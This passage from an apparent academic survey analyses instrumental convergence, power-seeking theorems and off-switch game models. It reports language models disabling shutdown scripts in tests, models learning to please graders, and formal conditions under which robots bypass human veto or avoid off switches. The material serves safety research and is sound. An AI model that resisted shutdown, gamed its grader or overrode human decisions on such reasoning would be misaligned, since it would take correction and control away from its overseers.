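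Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checkable tasks, but did not find the effect.

Varied training may help explain why some models become reward-seekers. Suppose a model has a trick that works in only one environment and uses it in 10% of its attempts there. It also considers what the grader wants in 1% of its attempts in every environment. With five equally common environments, the model uses the trick in 2% of all attempts. If both habits have the same advantage, the formula in the Beam report implies that the trick at first spreads twice as fast as thinking about the grader. With a hundred environments, the model uses the trick in only 0.1% of all attempts, and thinking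 about the grader at first spreads ten times as fast as the trick.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can also make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop Trait Selection Decomposition, a general way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several kinds of training. They want such measurements to give researchers a shared way to test arguments about training that are still mostly qualitative.

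Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes pleasing the grader as one of several related motivations that do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

These findings qualify Turner's argument without refuting it, since Turner's point was that reward doesn't become the aim automatically. They are harder to fit into Krakovna and Kramar's model. The goal "do whatever the grader rewards" is compatible with training, but a uniform draw from the compatible goals would hardly ever pick it, and training seems to favour it in at least some models. This goal also doesn't clearly lead to avoiding shutdown. A model that believed its grader rewarded accepting shutdown would have a reason to accept. A model that cared only about its score on the current task would give no weight to later rewards, so it would have no reason to stay on afterwards and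 wouldn't meet the theorem's condition on discounting.

### Do language models that resist shutdown confirm the theorems?

In tests published since 2025, researchers have given language models a series of tasks and let them discover that their computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled or rewrote the shutdown script, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. How often they did this varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions.

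This is weak evidence for the theorems, although it looks like the behaviour they predict. Krakovna did not intend the result to cover language models, though it might extend to some that developers have fine-tuned. Language models' training data also includes a great deal about machines being switched off, so shutdown is hardly new to them in the theorem's sense. The theorem is also about shares of goals, and one model is only a single case, whether it resists or complies. Even a model that complies is consistent with the theorem, which allows up to 1/(n+1) of the versions to choose shutdown.

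Simpler explanations are also possible. A model told to finish its tasks may treat the shutdown as one more obstacle, especially if nobody has said which instruction takes priority. If clearer wording stops the behaviour, confusion is a better explanation than a wish to survive. Training on coding problems could also teach a habit of working around whatever blocks a solution. A model that seeks reward might disable the script because it expects the grader to count finished tasks. The model might also have a longer-term goal that being switched off would frustrate, and only in that case would it resemble the agent in the theorems.

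Experiments could tell some of these apart. Researchers could apply Højmark and colleagues' method to shutdown by teaching one copy of a model that its grader rewards allowing shutdown, and another copy that the grader rewards finishing the task. If only the second copy resisted shutdown, the model would probably be following the grader. If both resisted, the cause would have to be something else, such as a habit or a goal of the model's own.

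Testing the theorem itself would take many agents. Researchers could train them in Brown and Young's mazes without an exit, then test them in new mazes with an exit that ends the episode and count how many avoid it. If the counting argument describes trained agents, more of them should avoid the exit when the maze has more places worth returning to. Training other agents without the penalty of 0.1 per step would also show whether learning that extra steps are penalised makes agents avoid the exit less.

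## Arguments that most goals favour the same means

The original arguments for instrumental convergence do not involve symmetries or orbits, so they may not need the theorems' assumptions about the agent.

### How much rationality the original arguments assume

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems that can improve themselves will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and come to approximate the rational agent of economics. A talk on the same ideas, *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), gives the example of a chess program that also has to play draughts. When the games compete for its time, the program has to decide how much each matters, and a utility function can record the answer. The drives towards survival and resources come later in the argument, so they need another defence if self-improving systems don't become maximisers.

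In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom calls an agent intelligent if it is good at prediction, planning and finding means to its ends. For example, an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has some reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to have a utility function.

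Comparing the chances of success is enough to tell whether a means helps with an all-or-nothing goal, but many goals can be partly achieved. Suppose a robot has two reports to write, and extra computing time would raise its chance of finishing at least one from 80% to 90% but lower its chance of finishing both from 50% to 30%. Whether the computing time helps depends on how much finishing a second report matters to the robot. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Expected utility is one such account, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require it.

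Bostrom also argues that agents will usually keep their final goals, since an agent that still has a goal later is more likely to achieve it. There are exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the general claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips isn't then neglecting a goal it has. But an agent that ranks all its present options by how many paperclips they lead to would refuse to give up that goal, other things being equal. The case for goal preservation may therefore depend on assuming that the agent maximises utility, and not only that it reasons about means and ends.

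### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates the two claims in Bostrom's thesis, calling them Goal Realization (the means are useful) and Goal Pursuit (agents will pursue them). We need a theory of choice to get from the first to the second. Thorstad notes that many arguments for this step assume that AI agents optimise their goals, often by doing something like maximising expected utility.

Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*, pointing out that being a billionaire would help with many of our goals, but most of us don't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to upgrade itself first, because that would delay the milk.

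One reply is that gaining power would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so claiming that the downside is small already assumes something about its desires. To predict what an agent will pursue, we have to specify its alternatives and how it chooses among them.

### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

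*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one, which changes the region's state and can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it picks a feasible strategy with the highest utility.

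Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, where humans live. Let u be the most utility it can get elsewhere without taking anything from that region. Theorem 2 states that if the agent can extract resources there at no lasting cost, and those resources make some total above u possible elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. If Δu is the most utility the agent could lose there, the conclusion still holds when

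best total elsewhere with the resources > u + Δu.

One example of the model is a universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent's region contains two 0s and the human region contains two 1s. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region. If it leaves the human region alone, it can burn one of its own bits and flip the other, for a score of 1. If it burns both human bits, it can flip both of its own and score 2, so a maximiser burns the human bits. If the agent also valued each 1 in the human region at w, leaving that region alone would score 1 + 2w, so it would leave the region alone only if w were at least 1/2.

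Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof assumes that the agent chooses the best option. A satisficer with a threshold of 1 might leave the humans alone, since a score of 1 is good enough, but one with a threshold of 2 has to burn both human bits. The proof therefore works with a weaker assumption, that the agent's threshold is higher than anything it can achieve without the resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also warn that a satisficer could meet its threshold by building a powerful maximiser. The proof doesn't average by probability, because nothing in the model happens by chance.

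The theorems assume that the agent is indifferent to the human region, so they don't establish how many goals would make an agent indifferent, or how likely that is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that such an agent would find the Earth worth stripping for resources, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. It would trade with humans only while it gained more from trading than from taking their resources. The division into separate regions is one of the detailed assumptions that Tarsney objects to in such theorems.

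### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney's own model makes fewer assumptions about the environment. It uses decision trees, diagrams of choices and chance events that end in outcomes. The number of possible outcomes is finite and at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice it might reach, and can include randomising. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes, so we can describe any position in the tree by the set of lotteries available from it. In this model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

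The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know its utility function. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing the function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is.
- Every region of possible utility functions with non-zero volume has some probability.
- The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

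The agent flips a coin when two options tie, and is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximising them. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if, under every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose a position with more of that power as one with less. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more power, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent does so with probability 1.

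| Proposition | What the more powerful position offers | How convergent this is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strictly |
| 2 | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolutely |
| 3 | A copy of the other position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weakly |
| 4 | A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each lottery in any direction | Strictly |

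For Proposition 1, the extra lotteries can't make a maximiser worse off, and some utility functions rank one of the extra lotteries above everything in the smaller set. If s is the probability of drawing one of these, the agent chooses the larger set with probability

s + (1 − s)/2,

which is more than half because s is greater than zero.

The argument for Proposition 2 starts with the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set. The agent must prefer some outcome to another, and the larger set allows a little probability to be moved from the worse outcome to the better one, so it always contains a lottery the agent likes more. The agent would therefore accept some loss or risk to get the larger set. Tarsney suggests that survival usually gives an agent the larger set in this sense. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing.

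Gallow complains that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. These two propositions come close to being true by definition themselves, and Tarsney accepts that they are fairly elementary. Tarsney also accepts that real choices will rarely meet their conditions. Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other.

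Proposition 3 covers some of these cases by relabelling outcomes, as the orbit theorems do, but the result is weaker. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it has more power in this sense. But an agent that prefers A to B goes up and an agent that prefers B to A goes down, with or without the second lottery, so the odds of going up or down are even.

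### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney then proves that no ranking of every pair of positions can be convergent in this way (Proposition 5). Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out an outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

| Utilities of the outcomes | Rule out the worst | Raise the best |
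|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection from the worst one, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of its favourite. Tarsney's three conditions allow almost all the probability to fall on either type, so they don't determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

We can make a prediction if we also know how the utilities are distributed. If they are scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one x, ruling out the worst is better when x is above 1/3. This happens two-thirds of the time if each utility is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. But the prediction then depends on the distribution as well as on the agent's power.

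The problem is smaller for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such power would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot of utility by trying to gain it. In a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can get close to absolute power, convergence may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

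### Does the agent have to maximise expected utility?

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises utility, but Proposition 2 also holds for many other agents if they can commit to a plan. Suppose a draw picks one of ten tickets. Tickets 1–3 pay prize A, 4–6 pay B and 7–10 pay C. An agent can accept the draw as it is, or first pick up a tool that changes the prize on one ticket. The tool can move 10 percentage points of probability from any prize to any other, so the example meets the conditions of Proposition 2.

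An agent that values prizes A, B and C at 10, 4 and 0 can use the tool to change ticket 7 from C to A. It then does better if ticket 7 comes up and equally well otherwise, so it can favour the change by dominance alone, without averaging over tickets. The draw's expected utility rises from 4.2 to 5.2, and its risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² rises from 1.98 to 2.92. If trying to get the tool could instead leave the agent with C for certain, an expected-utility maximiser would accept up to about a 19% chance of that outcome, and the risk-weighted agent up to about 18%. An agent that prefers A to C but has no view on how B compares with either would also want the tool, provided it never picks a plan when it prefers another available one.

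The argument still requires the agent to choose the best option. A satisficer with a threshold of 4 might leave the tool behind, since the draw is already worth 4.2. With a threshold of 5, it would have to take the tool.

The ability to commit matters because an agent's later choices may differ from the plan it now thinks best. Gallow calls an agent *resolute* if it picks a plan and sticks to it, and *sophisticated* if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them. Suppose a sophisticated agent uses the same risk-weighted rule and faces a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, it gets 10. If it lands tails, it chooses between a certain 3 and a second coin flip for 10 or nothing.

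| | Take the certain 3 | Take the second flip |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the later choice | 3 | 2.5 |
| Value of the whole plan, judged at the start | 4.75 | 5.63 |

At the start, the agent prefers the second flip to the certain 3, but it knows that it will take the 3 if it gets the chance. It therefore prefers to have the 3 removed, even though this shrinks its set of lotteries. A resolute agent would keep the option and ignore it. An expected utility maximiser has no conflict, because it values the second flip at 5 and so prefers it to the 3 at both times.

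This doesn't yet refute Proposition 1, which is about how likely a random agent is to choose the larger set. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 3 and 0 to the three outcomes. The agent prefers the larger set in three of them, prefers the smaller set in one and is indifferent in two.

But other trees do refute it for sophisticated risk-weighted agents. Suppose the agent names a prize and has a 50% chance of getting it immediately. If it doesn't, it chooses a lottery that gives one prize with probability 70% and each of the other two with probability 15%. A larger menu adds a coin flip between any two prizes to this later choice. With prizes worth 10, 5 and 0, the agent would then choose a coin flip between the best two, which is worth 6.25, over the 70% lottery, which is worth 6.06. At the start, however, the plan with the 70% lottery is worth 7.89 and the plan with the coin flip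 only 7.81. Because the agent foresees that it would choose the coin flip, it prefers the smaller menu, regardless of which prize has which value. If its random utilities are nearly always close to 10, 5 and 0 in some order, it will nearly always choose less power.

Proposition 2 fails for this agent too. The larger menu can also let the agent shift a tiny amount of probability between any two prizes, which meets the proposition's conditions but doesn't make up for the loss. So both propositions require averaging by probability unless the agent can commit, in which case another assumption can replace it.

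Even an expected utility maximiser can want to restrict its later choices if someone has predicted them. In one of Gallow's cases, an AI wants paperclips, and a perfect predictor has already given it 100 if the predictor foresaw that the AI would later hand over 1. The AI treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction. If it knows the prediction when it chooses, it gains nothing by handing over the paperclip, so it will refuse and therefore expects to have received nothing. If it gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, it will hand over the 1 and expects to finish with 9. A sophisticated AI therefore gives up the 90. Tarsney's model excludes cases like this by fixing the probability of every chance event in advance.

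### Random desires without a general drive for power

Gallow also considers an agent with random goals, but mostly lets those goals depend on the agent's actions as well as on outcomes. Each possible world gets a random value, distributed symmetrically around an average that is the same for every world. The values are independent, so knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

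If worlds include the agent's own choices, as complete histories do, neither action's set of lotteries can contain the other's, so Tarsney's Propositions 1 and 2 never apply. This explains much of the disagreement between the two. Tarsney grants that an aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence, but suggests that weaker forms of convergence might still hold, since a random agent is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

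Gallow proves that with only two actions, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more actions, the agent is biased towards those that leave less to chance. If the random values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for an action with a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin flip. Averaging two random values tends to cancel out extremes, so a certain result is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. Given one certain action and two coin flips, all leading to different worlds, the agent picks the certain action about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%.

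Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose the agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. The first prize has a 10% chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits on the first day 90% of the time. This is compatible with Gallow's result about pairs, because any two of the ten plans are equally likely to be preferred, but nine of the ten begin with waiting.

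A third bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. If the three possible results have random values from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time, because keeping them gives it the better of two values instead of a single one.

None of these is a general bias towards survival, resources or technology. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If it can play up to three times, three of its four plans begin with playing. A bias towards having more choices later can therefore favour risking death, while a bias against leaving things to chance counts against playing. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow acknowledged that the two biases can conflict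 and that it is hard to say which would be stronger.

Gallow described the paper's account of rationality as "just standard expected utility theory", but not all of the results depend on that theory. The result that an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions does depend on it. If the agent instead uses risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² and the values are normally distributed, it prefers a guaranteed outcome to a coin flip between two other worlds about 59% of the time, rather than half.

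Every prize is certain, so the bias towards waiting for a prize doesn't depend on averaging by probability. It also doesn't depend on the agent choosing the best option, because a satisficer waits 90% of the time too, as long as at least one plan meets its threshold.

The assumption that values are independent matters more. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds almost equally if they contain the same number of paperclips and differ only in which button it pressed. Its choices then depend mostly on the paperclips, and having more ways to make them becomes useful again. Gallow's results therefore cast doubt on predicting a drive for power when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but they don't rule out such a drive in agents with goals like this one.

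### An argument from persistence

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid random goals altogether. If an agent has to keep running and keep its goal in order to succeed, the possibility that humans will intervene lowers how much it can expect to achieve:

expected achievement = X* − v·L,

where X* is what it would expect to achieve without intervention, v is the probability of intervention and L is the expected loss if it happens. Reducing v therefore helps with every goal that meets Clark's conditions. Clark presents this as an answer to Gallow, since it doesn't depend on how goals are distributed.

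The claim depends heavily on its conditions, and Clark calls it "nearly analytic" once they are stated. The agent must believe that human intervention neither provides evidence about its goal nor helps catch its mistakes, and its goal can't inherently require human welfare. Clark accepts that the argument establishes an incentive and not a prediction. It shows that any agent meeting these conditions has the incentive, without assuming a distribution over goals, but to predict how common the incentive is, we would need to know how many agents meet them.

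Clark assumes all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but this part of the argument requires weaker assumptions. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 and being stopped is worth 0. Cutting the chance of being stopped from 20% to 10% raises expected utility from 80 to 90. For an agent that weights probabilities by r(p) = p², risk-weighted utility rises from 64 to 81. Dominance is enough to give both agents an incentive to avoid being stopped, although they would give up different amounts to do so. An agent with no preference between finishing and being stopped has no such incentive, and Clark accepts that the argument doesn't cover agents designed to have incomplete preferences.

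## The off-switch game

Clark's argument excludes agents that treat human intervention as evidence about their own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models such an agent.

### How the game works

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

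- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The robot's payoff is always the human's utility. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

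gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive if the robot thinks U might be positive and might be negative.

Suppose U is 10 or −6 with even odds. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the human vetoes the action when U is −6. The gain of 3 is the expected loss that the veto prevents.

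Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to Good's theorem on free information. Good's theorem is about an agent that can observe some evidence E before choosing an option f:

Σ P(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f).

The sum runs over everything the agent might observe. The inequality holds because the option that looked best beforehand is still available afterwards, so the agent changes its choice only if it finds something better. In the example, the evidence is the human's answer. After a "yes" the robot would act and get 10, and after a "no" it would switch off and get 0. The left side is therefore 5 and the right side is 2.

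The argument works only if the human's answer depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act at once.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. The human allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

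0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.5 × e × 6 = 5 − 8e.

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.375. Above that, the robot acts without asking.

The more certain the robot is about U, the fewer human mistakes it tolerates. A robot that is certain U is 10 expects only 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so any chance of a human mistake is a reason to bypass the human. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

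They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a higher β means a less reliable human. At β = 4, the human wrongly stops the action worth 10 about 8% of the time and wrongly allows the one worth −6 about 18% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.07. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

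gain = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how strongly the human's answer responds to U. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it equally often but at random. In the toddler's case, σ is small because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the slope is small because the toddler's answers have little to do with safe driving.

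Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the formula for mistakes. They show that only five numbers matter: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

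P(good) × P(allows it) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allows it) × average loss.

(The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the second term, but the proof has the right one.)

This version separates the two kinds of mistake. If the human never allows a bad action but vetoes good ones with probability v, waiting is worth 5 − 5v, and the robot bypasses the human once v is above 0.6. If the human never vetoes a good action but allows bad ones with probability w, waiting is worth 5 − 3w, which never falls below 2, the value of bypassing the human. The robot therefore has no reason to bypass a human who approves everything, even though that human provides no protection.

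### Does the robot have to maximise expected utility?

With a rational human who knows U, we can compare the options without using any probabilities:

| | If U is 10 | If U is −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |

Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than each of them in one of the two cases. Any agent that respects dominance will therefore wait, whether it is cautious, reckless or unable to put a probability on U. The argument here can use dominance instead of averaging by probability.

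The assumption that the agent chooses the best option is harder to drop. A satisficer with a threshold of 2 accepts both acting and waiting, so it bypasses the human half the time. A Boltzmann chooser with T = 1 waits in about 95% of cases and acts without asking in about 5%. The proof requires only that the agent never picks a dominated option, which is a weaker condition than maximising expected utility.

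The proof also assumes that utility depends only on outcomes, so the action has the same value whether or not the human approved it first. If the robot slightly preferred acting on its own initiative, acting and deferring would no longer tie in the first column. The goal must also stay fixed, but Neth points out that a proposal might change what the human wants, and a robot could even have a reason to make the human's preferences easier to satisfy.

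Asking no longer dominates if it carries any penalty, because acting at once is then strictly better when U is 10. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that a robot with no uncertainty will then never wait, even for a perfectly rational human. In the example, an expected utility maximiser would accept a penalty of up to 3 to ask, while a risk-seeking agent that uses risk-weighted utility with r(p) = √p would accept only about 1.76.

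Human mistakes have the same effect. Waiting can now lead to −6, which is worse than switching off, and it can forgo a gain of 10 that the robot would have got by acting. The choice depends on how the robot weighs these risks:

| Error rate | Rule | Act | Switch off | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Expected utility | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | Wait |
| 0.35 | Risk-seeking, √p | 5.31 | 0 | 5.15 | Act |
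| 0.30 | Expected utility | 2 | 0 | 2.6 | Wait |
| 0.30 | Cautious, p² | −2 | 0 | −0.44 | Switch off |

The maximiser waits if the human's error rate is below 0.375. The risk-seeking agent acts without waiting once the rate reaches about 0.32, and the cautious one switches itself off once it reaches 0.25. So when the human can err, the claim that the robot waits whenever waiting has the highest expected utility depends on the robot averaging utilities by probability.

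The cautious agent is a counterexample only to the claim that the robot waits. It doesn't bypass its off switch, and in this game caution of this kind never makes a robot bypass the human when a maximiser would wait. Compared with acting, waiting lowers the chance of getting 10 from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − e) and raises the chance of avoiding −6 from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5e. The function p² is steeper above 0.5 than below it, so the agent gives relatively more weight to avoiding the loss. The same reasoning works for any belief about U and any weighting function that gets steeper as p rises. The function √p gets flatter, so the risk-seeking agent starts acting at a lower value of e. Bypassing is therefore a greater concern with risk-seeking robots than with cautious ones.

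### Neth's objections

Neth argues that deference isn't guaranteed unless the robot maximises expected utility, is certain it will update correctly, and has perfect access to what the human wants. This seems to conflict with the dominance argument, under which the first two conditions don't matter.

The conflict comes from two versions of the game, one in which the human's decision takes effect automatically and one in which the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself. The two versions give the same result when the human is rational, access is perfect and the robot handles the answer correctly, so there was no need to distinguish them in the original paper.

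In the automatic version, a robot with perfect access waits because waiting dominates its other options, so it doesn't need to update. If the robot decides for itself, it has to trust its own later reasoning. If it expects to respond to the answer by doing the opposite of what it should with probability m, listening is worth 5 − 8m even with a perfect human, just as if the human made the mistakes. Neth thinks an advanced AI would probably assign such failures some probability, since it is a physical system that can malfunction.

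In this version, an agent that rejects expected utility may avoid asking when answers can mislead. With an error rate of 0.30, the cautious agent would act after a "yes", because the action then has a 70% chance of being good and a risk-weighted value of 1.84. But before hearing the answer, it values the plan of acting after a "yes" at −0.44. If it can't commit itself to ignoring the answer, it prefers to switch off without asking, even though asking has no penalty. Neth, drawing on Buchak, attributes this kind of aversion to information to the extra weight such agents give to the risk of misleading evidence. When no answer can mislead and the agent handles answers correctly, listening is as good as waiting, and the dominance argument applies again.

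The third assumption matters even for a perfect maximiser that updates correctly. Neth adapts a story by Stuart Russell in which a robot, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for a human, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40. If Rob can rely on Alice's answer, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if the answer misrepresents her preferences with probability ε, because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception, asking is worth

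40.5 − 41ε,

so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. In Russell's original story, the value ranges from −40 to 60. Booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob would tolerate an error rate of up to about 31%.

Good's theorem still holds in the hotel case, because Rob can learn Alice's answer without deferring to it. At ε = 2%, Rob would be willing to hear her answer if it could then act as it liked. But it would book even after a refusal, because booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8.

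One response is that Rob is right to overrule Alice if her answers really are unreliable. Neth accepts this when Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and now they have to specify the robot's beliefs about those preferences correctly instead. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill. A robot that was confident enough might, without asking anyone, carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turned the sky orange.

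Designers might try to build a robot that ignores the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts this would work, because a robot needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, including playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### A human with incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues also study a human with several utility functions rather than one, who allows the action only if it is better by all of them. They prove that waiting for such a human is never dominated if the human is rational, so the robot may always wait, though the result doesn't require it to. If the action is better by one function and worse by another, the robot has no preference between acting and waiting, and a rule that lets it choose freely would permit either.

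The result is safest if the robot compares acting with waiting case by case. Suppose the human cares about money and free time, and the robot's action is equally likely to gain 10 units of money and lose 1 of time or to do the reverse. The human has no preference between the action and the status quo in either case, so keeps the status quo. Waiting is therefore worth 0 in both money and time. Acting is worth an average of 4.5 in each, so a robot that averages each utility function over its uncertainty would prefer to act.

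Forcing the human to choose makes things worse. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting them decline. Benavoli and colleagues show that people forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions, which looks to the robot like mistakes. A robot that is certain of their utility will then bypass them.

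A set of 1,000 simulations tested the role of uncertainty by having a robot learn from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never waited for the human's decision. Robots that tracked their uncertainty did, even when they calculated it only approximately. This suggests that tracking uncertainty matters more than calculating it exactly, which is encouraging because exact updating is hard.

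### A robot with the wrong beliefs

A robot can also be uncertain in the wrong way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework that includes the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is.

Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky action worth either 2 or −50 with even odds. The human knows which and tells the robot what to do. In 10% of cases, however, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the robot thinks the bad result is worth 54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, and since no other result is worth more than 2, the expected value is at most

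0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

No strategy by the human can make it positive. Adding an off switch that the robot can choose whether to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects 54 from carrying on. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This strategy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, a faulty robot will still avoid the point where the command works if it finds a way to do so.

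The faulty robot maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule throughout. The earlier theorems don't cover it because they assume the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey argues that designers want an off switch for when something else has gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers could check separately.

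### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human, free communication of the human's decision and a shared payoff.

In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files for a human. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

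| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The human therefore refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which is worth

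(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

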